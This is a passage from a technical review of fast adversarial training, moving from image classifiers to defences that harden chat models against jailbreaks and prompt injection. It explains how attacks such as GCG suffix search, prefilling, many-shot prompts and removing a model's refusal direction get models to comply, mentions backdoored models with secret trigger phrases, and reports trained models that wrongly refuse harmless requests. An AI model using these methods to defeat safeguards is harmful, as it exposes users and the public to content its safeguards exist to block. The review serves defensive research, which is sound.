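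For a developer who mainly wants to avoid a failed run, it matters how many times each method has been run. LIET has small spreads on all three datasets, but three successful runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 63%. Even nine successful runs, assuming each was equally likely to fail, only lower that limit to 28%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 successful runs in a row.

Multi-step training has collapsed less often than single-step training. Teymourian and colleagues trained with PGD-2 on 18 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, with three seeds for nearly all of them, and none collapsed at the budgets they used. PGD-2 needs three pairs of passes per batch, compared with two for single-step training. It is 1 to 3 points less robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, but it scores 39% to 44% on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM fails. Averaged PGD is stable and more robust, if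 enough compute is available.

A risk of failure matters less if the developer can detect a failure and train again. If a run takes time T and fails with probability p, getting one good network takes T/(1 − p) on average. With LIET on CIFAR-10, a failure rate of 50% would bring the average to 5,210 seconds, less than the 7,027 seconds for a single run of averaged PGD. The two times would be equal at a failure rate of 63%. This comparison leaves out the time for AutoAttack, which the developer would need to run on every network because PGD can miss a failure. It also assumes the developer has time for a second run, which may not be true if each run takes weeks.

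### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark covers one perturbation budget, and its ranking doesn't hold at larger ones. FGSM-PGI is among the best methods at 8/255 but has almost no robustness at 16/255, where N-FGSM still works. The benchmark also omits PGD-2, so it includes no method between one attack step and full PGD training.

All its networks have 18 layers. When Teymourian and colleagues used a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 45.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ELLE averaged 16.89%, NuAT 7.13% and FGSM with a random start 0.00%. On wide networks, ELLE's penalty often grew too large for the computer to represent, which ruined the run.

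Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, may behave differently. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small one on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and it didn't collapse. It scored 21.91% under AutoAttack, about the same as with N-FGSM or PGD-2. But on PathMNIST, plain FGSM reached only 8.02%, compared with 43.09% for PGD-2.

The benchmark trains every network from scratch, but many developers adapt an already robust network to new data. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* that plain FGSM works well in this setting. When they adapted a robust transformer to several image collections at 8/255, FGSM took about a quarter of the time of PGD-7 and was 1.39 points less robust on average. At 4/255, the difference in robustness was 0.39 points.

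Fixes for catastrophic overfitting brought no benefit there. On a collection of object photographs, GradAlign added 51% to the training time and left average robustness unchanged at 53.68%. FGSM overfitted catastrophically at 16/255 when Zhao and Bagchi retrained every layer, but stayed stable up to 32/255 when they retrained only the final layer. They suggest the frozen layers prevent the network from changing its features enough to collapse.

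Their scores are peak accuracies under PGD-10, so they could hide a late collapse or masked gradients. A late collapse is unlikely for the networks with a retrained final layer, because their PGD accuracy held steady through all 40 epochs.

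## How cheap attacks are used to train language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often write prompts, called jailbreaks, that get the models to comply anyway. Adversarial training can make jailbreaks less effective, but it needs a different kind of attack from the one used on images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

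### Why the attack moves inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change a token by a small amount. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that converting text to tokens isn't differentiable, so a gradient attack can't act on the text directly.

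The model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and later layers turn the embeddings into further lists, called activations. An attacker can change either by any amount, so gradient steps work on them much as they do on pixels. An embedding attack changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, and a latent attack changes the activations at one or more layers.

The changed numbers usually don't correspond to any real text, so someone who can only type prompts can't carry out either attack. Developers use these attacks in training as a substitute for jailbreaks, hoping that a model that resists the attacks will also resist harmful prompts made of ordinary tokens.

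The alternative is to search through tokens during training. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, looks for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model comply. At each step it uses gradients to suggest token replacements, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to see which works best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a training method that uses this search, and a collection of harmful requests, also called HarmBench, that most later studies use.

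Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted the passes that R2D2 needs. Each time it updates an attack, it takes five GCG steps, with 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step, or 2,570 passes in all. An embedding attack with ten steps needs ten forward and ten backward passes. The table compares R2D2 with their two embedding methods, CAT and CAPO:

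| Method | Passes per attack | Harmful prompts per batch | Weight updates | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 32 | 2,000 | 165,632,000 |
| CAT | 20 | 8 | 780 | 234,000 |
| CAPO | 20 | 64 | 360 | 552,960 |

R2D2 needs about 700 times as many passes as CAT in total, but only 128.5 times as many per attack. The rest of the difference comes from training length and batch size, since R2D2 computes 64,000 attacks and CAT computes 6,240.

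Pass counts can also exaggerate the difference in GPU time, because a GPU can test many GCG candidates at once. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

### Early methods for text classifiers

Researchers first used embedding attacks to make text classifiers more accurate on clean text. In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied virtual adversarial training to text. This method uses one gradient step to find a small change to the embeddings that strongly alters the classifier's prediction, then trains the classifier to keep its prediction the same despite the change. It needs no labels, so the classifier can also learn from unlabelled text.

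SMART and FreeLB, both published in 2020, applied adversarial training to larger pretrained language models. SMART also takes one step, and penalises the resulting change in the model's output. FreeLB takes a few steps and accumulates weight gradients at each one, much like free training on images. All three methods were mainly meant to improve accuracy on clean text, and an attack can help with that even if it doesn't find the most harmful change.

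### CAT: refusing under an embedding attack

Chat models need a different training goal, because a developer cares about one kind of mistake in particular. Image training usually looks for any change that makes the classifier wrong. In CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, the attack is targeted, meaning that it tries to produce a specific harmful answer. Each training example contains a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." CAT then works like this:

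1. Give every token i in the prompt its own change δᵢ, with an l2 length of at most ε.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

3. Keep each δᵢ inside its l2 ball throughout.
4. Update the weights to reduce

$$-\tfrac12\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u).$$

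Here f gives the probability of an answer. With the attack in place, the first term of the loss raises the probability of the refusal and the second lowers that of the harmful answer. The third term keeps the model useful by training it on seven ordinary conversations, with prompts x_u and answers y_u, for every harmful prompt.

If the attack leaves the model with a 20% probability of refusing and a 60% probability of giving the harmful answer, the first two terms add up to 0.55. If training changes these probabilities to 90% and 1%, the sum falls to −2.25. The second term accounts for most of the fall, and it could keep falling because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training and produced models that refused harmless requests too, so they set a cutoff for each of the first two terms, beyond which further improvement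 barely lowers the loss.

They set ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings. They describe budgets of 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, although their detailed settings list 0.3 for the two small models under CAT. Because each token has its own budget, the maximum total length of the change grows with the square root of the number of tokens, reaching 5ε for a 25-token prompt.

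To save memory, they stored each original weight in 4 bits and used LoRA, a technique that trains only small matrices added to each linear layer. Fu and Wang (2026) also used LoRA in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, and trained a model of 7 billion weights with CAT in about 15 minutes.

### CAPO: training on preferences

CAPO uses the same attack but a different loss, which needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f₀, and computes

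$$h=\log\frac{f(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

The loss is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With the β of 0.25 that Xhonneux and colleagues used for Gemma, the loss is lowest at h = 2. At that point, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e², or about 7.4, times as high in the trained model under attack as in the original model without an attack. Going beyond this target raises the loss again, so training does not keep pushing the harmful answer's probability towards zero, and the model is less likely to end up refusing everything. The frozen copy of the original model is always given the unaltered prompt, because attacking it too made training unstable in early trials.

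### How well CAT and CAPO work

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests with GCG and two other jailbreak methods. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, while PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works. They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the commanding style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story", and counted how many the model answered. The attack columns show attack success rates:

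| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
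| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

(The source labels the Zephyr CAT model as CAPO in this table but as CAT in its text and settings. The text also gives R2D2's figure for PAIR as 40%.)

Training on embedding attacks clearly helps against GCG, an attack not used in that training. Its effect on PAIR varies much more. R2D2 trains on GCG and stops it completely, but the resulting model refuses more than half of the harmless requests.

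The attack is essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but without an attack, the GCG attack's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40. With so few requests, even a measured rate of 0% is consistent with a true rate as high as 7%.

The two methods appeared to reduce usefulness only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral's score fell from 54.3% to 50.7% with CAT. But such tests don't measure how well a model writes, and developers usually run them without the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. A model can therefore refuse many requests in a chat and still score well. Fu and Wang instead had a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The original Mistral won 91% of these comparisons, and the CAT-trained version won 16%. Llama-2's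 win rate fell much less, from 87% to 68%.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues moved the attack from the embeddings to the activations. They reasoned that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so an attack there might trigger bad behaviour without anyone finding a prompt that causes it. Their untargeted attack takes gradient steps that raise the loss on desirable text, and the model then learns to produce that text anyway. They also keep the altered activations within the range seen in the current batch, so that the attack doesn't move them to values the model would never use.

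They attacked a single layer, chosen by trying several. Early layers worked best (layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa, a text classifier). They tested whether this training removed backdoors they had planted, rather than whether it stopped jailbreaks. In Llama-2, latent attacks removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did with one collection of conversations, but worse with another. In some runs, both kinds of training strengthened a backdoor.

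Sheshadri and colleagues turned this into a defence against jailbreaks by making the attack targeted and spreading it over four layers. For Llama-2-7B-chat, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own l2 budget. The attack changes the activations for the prompt's tokens but not the answer's, and in the main experiments they combined it with an embedding attack. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per example for this method, which implies ten attack steps and one weight update.

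The attack and the model have opposite losses. If p is the probability of the harmful answer and q that of the refusal, the attack is chosen to reduce −log p − log(1 − q), and the model is trained to reduce −log q − log(1 − p). The term −log(1 − p) barely falls once the harmful answer is unlikely. Halving p from 50% to 25% lowers it by 0.41, but halving p from 1% to 0.5% lowers it by only 0.005. The corresponding term in CAT, which is log p before weighting, falls by 0.69 in both cases.

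This should make training less likely to suppress harmful answers too strongly. But when Xhonneux and colleagues tried this term with their own attack, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues got good results with it, using different data and an extra loss on harmless conversations. For Llama-3-8B, that extra loss penalises differences from the original model's predictions.

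The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs. Refusal training uses the same harmful requests without an attack. A prefilling attack supplies the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and the one in the table also includes GCG.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
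|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement against prefilling, GCG and the many-shot attack comes from refusal training alone, while PAIR became less successful only after adversarial training. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The attack success rates depend heavily on how the researchers judge an answer. Under a second automatic grader, GCG's success rate against the original model was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, although the training methods ranked similarly.

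Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2, but not Llama-3, against embedding attacks alone, so only the Llama-2 results show how much the latent attacks add. That training cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. R2D2 was worse against PAIR, at 6.5%, but better against GCG, at 0.7%. Adding latent attacks to the embedding attacks gave the best average robustness without increasing the number of passes.

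When Llama-3 was trained against an untargeted version of the latent attack instead of a targeted one, its protection was comparable or slightly worse in most tests but much worse against prefilling and GCG. Both attacks are designed to elicit a particular compliant answer, which may be why training against a targeted attack prepares the model for them better.

Targeted attacks were also more effective than preference training alone at removing backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that behaved harmfully when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, and trained them without the phrase. For one model, a separate scoring model rated the answers to prompts with the phrase at −10.1 before training. Preference training alone raised the score to −4.3, and adding latent attacks at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 raised it to 2.5.

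Latent training takes some effort to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation. All their models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

### ReFAT: removing the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues do without the gradient search altogether. Their method, ReFAT, builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues that chat models tend to represent the harmfulness of a request along a single direction in their activations. If someone removes this direction, the model often complies with requests that it would otherwise refuse. ReFAT removes the direction during training, so that the model learns to refuse without it:

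1. Every four updates, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the model. Record the activations at each layer for the last token of the request.
2. At each layer, subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. Scale the result to length 1 and call it r.
3. For harmful requests, replace each activation h with h − (r·h)r, which has no component along r. Do this with a fixed probability, and leave the activations alone otherwise.
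4. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests and to answer harmless ones normally.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4). The method removes the same direction from the activations of every harmful request, so it doesn't need to compute a separate attack for each prompt. It averages 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per example, compared with 11 of each for CAT. After training, the model runs without this removal.

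To justify the shortcut, Yu and colleagues examined how successful jailbreaks change the model's activations. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks all moved the activations of harmful requests against the refusal direction, towards those of harmless requests. When the researchers restored the component along the refusal direction, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This is good evidence that the direction matters to all four kinds of attack.

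They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible change, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones and found that the version from the last few layers was among the most damaging. A random direction is a poor attack in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a gradient search would have been a harder comparison.

The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automatic judges. The last column shows the rates for an attack that removes the refusal direction while the model is answering.

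| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
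| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

ReFAT's lead in the last column means little, because that attack is nearly the same as the one it trains on. Its results against PAIR are more impressive, because PAIR is unrelated to that training attack and the results hold on both models. The three methods that work on embeddings or activations perform similarly against GCG. The comparison with the latent model isn't fully fair, because Yu and colleagues used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of training one on their own data.

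GCG still succeeded when it made the ReFAT-trained model switch to Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from requests in more languages and styles.

### Why embedding attacks help against real prompts

Training on small changes to embeddings does not obviously prepare a model for jailbreaks. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.4 times that length apart, while CAT's usual budget is at most a tenth of that length. Replacing a single token can therefore take the prompt far outside the region that training covers, and GCG adds a string of new tokens.

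Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with a lower loss under embedding attacks also had a lower loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. The p-value they report implies that they computed this correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation based on a much simpler model. The only nonlinear operations in their transformer are the products in its attention layer. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each consisting of a list of numbers x and an answer y, followed by a new x whose answer the model must predict. The model first multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W. During training, an attacker may move the embedding of each example by up to ε. During testing, an attacker changes the original numbers x in the last M examples, by up to ρ for each example. This represents a jailbreak that adds tokens to the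 end of a prompt.

They prove that the trained model's error under the test attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+\text{a constant},$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a given W, a larger training budget ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. Training on changed embeddings can therefore protect against changed inputs. This makes sense in a linear model, where every change to an input also appears as a change to its embedding.

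The formula gives much less information about the size of the effect in a real model. If the smallest singular value were 1, a budget of 0.05 would lower the first term by less than a thousandth of one percent. The budget matters only if it is comparable to the smallest singular value. The result is also an upper limit on the error, so the actual error could behave differently. The proof also replaces the true training loss with a simpler one that is never smaller.

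### ER-CAT: evening out the embedding matrix

The bound also depends on how uneven the singular values are. Very large ones raise the numerator, and a very small one lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT that pulls the singular values of the embedding matrix towards their average:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2.$$

They call the result ER-CAT, for embedding-regularised CAT. It adds between 9% and 36% to the training time, depending on the model. They tested it on six models with six kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. The table shows GCG's success rate, followed by how often the model's answers beat those of the older OpenAI model:

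| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6%, 76.9% | 12.6%, 36.7% | 16.4%, 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6%, 91.0% | 7.4%, 15.8% | 7.6%, 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0%, 86.7% | 23.6%, 67.5% | 15.6%, 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2%, 86.0% | 3.4%, 45.7% | 2.4%, 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2%, 91.1% | 20.6%, 77.1% | 16.8%, 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8%, 64.0% | 18.0%, 41.8% | 16.0%, 40.4% |

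ER-CAT preserves far more of Vicuna's usefulness and makes Llama-2 more robust, but on Llama-3.1 it loses 16 points of usefulness and gains only one point of robustness against GCG.

It is doubtful that the penalty causes the improvements. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened with Vicuna. They tried six values of β between 0.2 and 1 and were surprised that the choice made little difference. They suspect the optimiser cancels out much of the change in weighting. They don't report a run with the lower adversarial weight and no penalty, which would settle the question.

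### Concentrating on the hardest examples

CAT gives every harmful prompt in a batch the same weight, even if the model already refuses most of them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the prompts where the attack still works. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attack unchanged and replaces the average adversarial loss with

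$$\lambda s+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\text{average of }e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big),$$

where Lᵢ is the loss on prompt i. The formula comes from minimising the worst average loss over all ways of reweighting the prompts, as long as the new weights stay within a distance s of equal ones. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant κ keeps the calculation stable.

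In effect, each prompt gets a weight proportional to e raised to the power Lᵢ/(λ + κ). If three prompts have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the third gets 38% of the weight when λ + κ is 10, slightly more than an equal share, and 79% when λ + κ is 1. WARDEN can learn λ along with the model's weights or solve for the best value at every update.

On Mistral-7B, solving for λ cut the average success rate of four attacks on a CAPO-trained model from 44.1% to 20.6%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered from 97.5% to 95%. Fixing λ at 5 instead raised the attack success rate to 53.6%, so adjusting λ is important. With CAT, solving for λ cut the rate from 10.0% to 5.6%.

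Some of the other gains came from refusing too many requests. On Zephyr, WARDEN lowered CAPO's average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, one version of WARDEN stopped every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests.

### MixAT: adding discrete attacks

In 2025, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues brought text changes back into training with MixAT, which combines embedding attacks with discrete ones, including paraphrases of the harmful requests. The discrete attacks let the model train on prompts that differ from the originals by much more than the embedding budget allows. MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT.

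Zhang and colleagues tested the released MixAT and CAT versions of Zephyr on 40 HarmBench requests. The average attack success rate was 1.25% for MixAT and 5% for CAT. GCG succeeded on none of the requests with MixAT and 15% with CAT. Adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered the average success rate to zero, and the model still answered every harmless request.

On Llama-3-8B, the released CAT model was instead more robust than the released MixAT model, with GCG succeeding on 2.5% of requests against CAT and 12.5% against MixAT. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT with the public code, GCG succeeded on 22.5%. The two CAT models therefore differed more from each other than either did from MixAT. The retrained model answered all the harmless requests and the released one answered 85%, so part of the released model's robustness may have come from refusing more often.

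## Whether one-step training gives language models only apparent robustness

CAT and CAPO use ten gradient steps for each attack. One step would take less computation, but image classifiers trained that way can lose their robustness to stronger attacks. No one appears to have reported such a collapse in a language model, but researchers have hardly looked for one, and the main experiment with one-step attacks on a chat model did not include the test that would reveal one.

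A language model can look more robust than it is in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- One-step attacks on its embeddings fail, but many-step attacks with the same budget succeed. This is catastrophic overfitting.
- All small changes to its embeddings fail, but jailbreaks written in ordinary text succeed, because they move the prompt much further than the training budget allows.
- A badly tuned attack fails, but a better one of the same kind succeeds. Here the test gave a false result.

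Using more attack steps during training usually prevents catastrophic overfitting, but it doesn't prepare a model for kinds of text that its training never covered or improve a weak test.

### The one-step CAPO experiment

Xhonneux and colleagues repeated CAPO training on Gemma-2B with one attack step instead of ten. They set the step size equal to the budget, as FGSM does, and changed no other settings. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points. The two ARC tests consist of school science questions.

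| Measure | Ten-step CAPO | One-step CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| GCG attack success rate | −52.5 | −62.5 |
| MMLU | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| ARC-Easy | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −4.4 | −5.0 |

GCG succeeded on 3 of 40 harmful requests against the one-step model and on 7 against the ten-step model. If the two models were equally robust, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in ten. The one-step model therefore looks about as robust as the ten-step model. It also looks slightly less useful.

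The low GCG success rate is indirect evidence against a collapse. A collapsed image classifier is about as vulnerable to multi-step attacks as one that never had adversarial training. If the language model had collapsed in the same way, GCG should have succeeded about as often as it did after CAPO training with no attack, which was 67.5% of the time.

That inference could be wrong if a collapse made the gradients misleading. GCG would then try poor candidates and could miss prompts that work, although bad gradients should weaken it less than they would weaken a pure gradient attack.

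A multi-step embedding attack within the training budget would show whether the one-step model's robustness is only apparent, but Xhonneux and colleagues don't report one. They tested the model only with GCG, because attacks take a lot of compute, and they don't say how many harmless requests it answered.

They did attack their other models with no limit on the size of the embedding change. The attack always succeeded, which they take as a sign that masked gradients were not protecting the models. But this check can't rule out catastrophic overfitting, because many-step attacks succeed on a collapsed model even within the limit, so they would also succeed without it.

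The single step was probably as long as the budget allowed. The attack moves every entry of an embedding by the step size, and Gemma-2B's embeddings have 2,048 entries. If the step size equals the l2 budget, the whole step is about 45 times too long, and the method shortens it to exactly the budget. In image classifiers, full-length steps most easily cause a collapse, so this experiment didn't avoid the problem by using a weak attack.

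One-step training cuts the number of attack steps tenfold, but it reduces total computation by less. By the formula Xhonneux and colleagues use to count passes, the total for a CAPO run falls by a factor of four, from 552,960 to 138,240. For CAT it falls by only about half, because most of each batch is ordinary conversations that need no attack. A CAT run on a model with 7 billion weights can take as little as 15 minutes, so one-step training would save a few minutes, which is a poor reason to accept an unknown risk. The saving could be worthwhile for larger models and datasets.

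### One-step attacks on text classifiers

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared one-step and multi-step embedding attacks on 1,000 film reviews. The two attacks moved over 90% of the embedding entries in the same direction, so the researchers concluded that the extra steps were redundant.

This agreement doesn't guarantee that the attacks will still agree later in training. Two random attacks would agree on half the entries, and 90% agreement corresponds to a cosine of 0.8 between the two sign patterns. Pan measured about the same cosine between one-step and multi-step attacks on an image classifier a few hundred updates before it collapsed, although the two measurements differ in their details.

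Yang and colleagues also measured the agreement on the wrong models for this purpose, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with multi-step adversarial training. Catastrophic overfitting would instead appear in a model trained on one-step attacks.

The training results for FAT are better evidence. FAT starts from a small random change with the same signs as the previous epoch's attack on the same text, then takes one gradient step. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers were trained with it for 30 epochs, which needs as many backward passes as 10 epochs with a five-step attack. Under four attacks that change words or characters, the classifiers trained with FAT were more robust than those trained with the other methods compared.

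They tested the network from the last epoch, not an earlier one that could have hidden a late collapse. The runs were also long. On AG News, which has 120,000 training texts, 30 epochs with 128 texts per batch would take about 28,000 updates, well beyond the point where image classifiers often collapse.

The direction of FAT's attack was also fairly steady. For the same text, 77% to 97% of its entries kept their sign from one epoch to the next. A collapse would probably make the direction change much more, although no one has checked this for text.

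All of this concerns classifiers with 2 to 14 labels. Yang and colleagues did not test chat models, because jailbreaks work differently from the word substitutions they studied.

### Five steps and ten steps in a chat model

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, compared different numbers of steps in a chat model, though they didn't try one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Their attack added ten trainable embeddings to the hidden instructions and adjusted them for five or ten steps. The table shows how often injections written in ordinary text then succeeded:

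| Position of the added embeddings | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random places in the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between two sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The five-step models were less robust in every case, but their results were still far from the undefended model's 98.1%. This looks like the ordinary effect of a weaker training attack. These results don't show what would happen with one-step training, since image classifiers can be fairly robust when trained with two steps and collapse when trained with one.

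Neither version was worth using. Training on fixed injections, with no search, gave a success rate of 1.8%. Training with the ten-step attack could also make the model much less useful. With the embeddings between sentences, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 45.2% after five-step training and 25.9% after ten-step training.

### Reasons for reassurance and doubt

Language-model training might avoid catastrophic overfitting because, unlike image training, it uses small l2 budgets, starts from pretrained weights and often changes the weights only through low-rank updates such as LoRA. The arguments below are inferences from image experiments, because no one has varied these features in a chat model and checked whether catastrophic overfitting occurs.

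Small budgets protect image classifiers from collapse, and collapse is rarer under l2 budgets than under l-infinity ones. But CAT's budgets, usually 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, may not be small. On CIFAR-10, a typical image has a length of about 30, and a full FGSM step at 8/255 has a length of 1.74, or about 6% of that. Plain FGSM training collapses at that step size. This comparison is crude because the risk depends on how sharply the loss bends over that distance, which could be very different in a language model.

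The protection also ends when developers raise the budget. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even N-FGSM, the version with stronger noise, overfits catastrophically at larger budgets. Some newer recipes for language models have no fixed budget. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the radius to infinity and limits the attack only by its number of steps. In a one-step version of this recipe, the step size alone would determine how far the attack goes.

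Pretrained weights might help by giving the model useful features before adversarial training starts. Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM worked well for adapting pretrained image models, but those models were already robust to small changes, which chat models usually aren't.

Adversarial training can also move a pretrained model's weights further than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The result was ordinary overfitting rather than a collapse, but the larger change in weights weakens the argument that a pretrained model stays close to a safe region.

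LoRA's low-rank updates restrict what training can change, and Zhao and Bagchi's FGSM training was more stable when they retrained only the last layer. But Xhonneux and colleagues applied LoRA to all the linear layers, so the early layers could change too.

A collapse may not require many trainable parameters anyway. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced one in a network with four filters. Lin and colleagues found that a few patterns came to dominate the early layers of a collapsed network, and a low-rank update could cause that kind of change. LoRA therefore seems the weakest of the three reasons for reassurance.

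The training data give another reason for doubt. CAT and CAPO attack only harmful requests, and the correct response is always the same refusal, so a model could learn to refuse whenever its embeddings look altered. This would resemble label leaking in image classifiers. One-step attacks might be especially easy to recognise, because a step from a zero start changes every entry of an embedding by the same amount. No one has tested for this shortcut. The shortcut can't fully explain the low GCG success rates, because GCG prompts contain only ordinary embeddings.

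A collapse seems unlikely in a short LoRA run with one of the usual budgets. The best evidence comes from the text classifiers, followed by the one-step CAPO result. The evidence against a collapse is much weaker for long runs, large budgets and training that updates all the weights.

### How long a collapse might take

The published chat-model runs may have been too short to collapse. CAPO made 360 weight updates and CAT made 780. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed after 19 epochs. At the usual batch size of 128, that is about 7,400 updates, 20 times as many as CAPO made. Pan's runs collapsed after roughly 7,400 to 8,200 updates.

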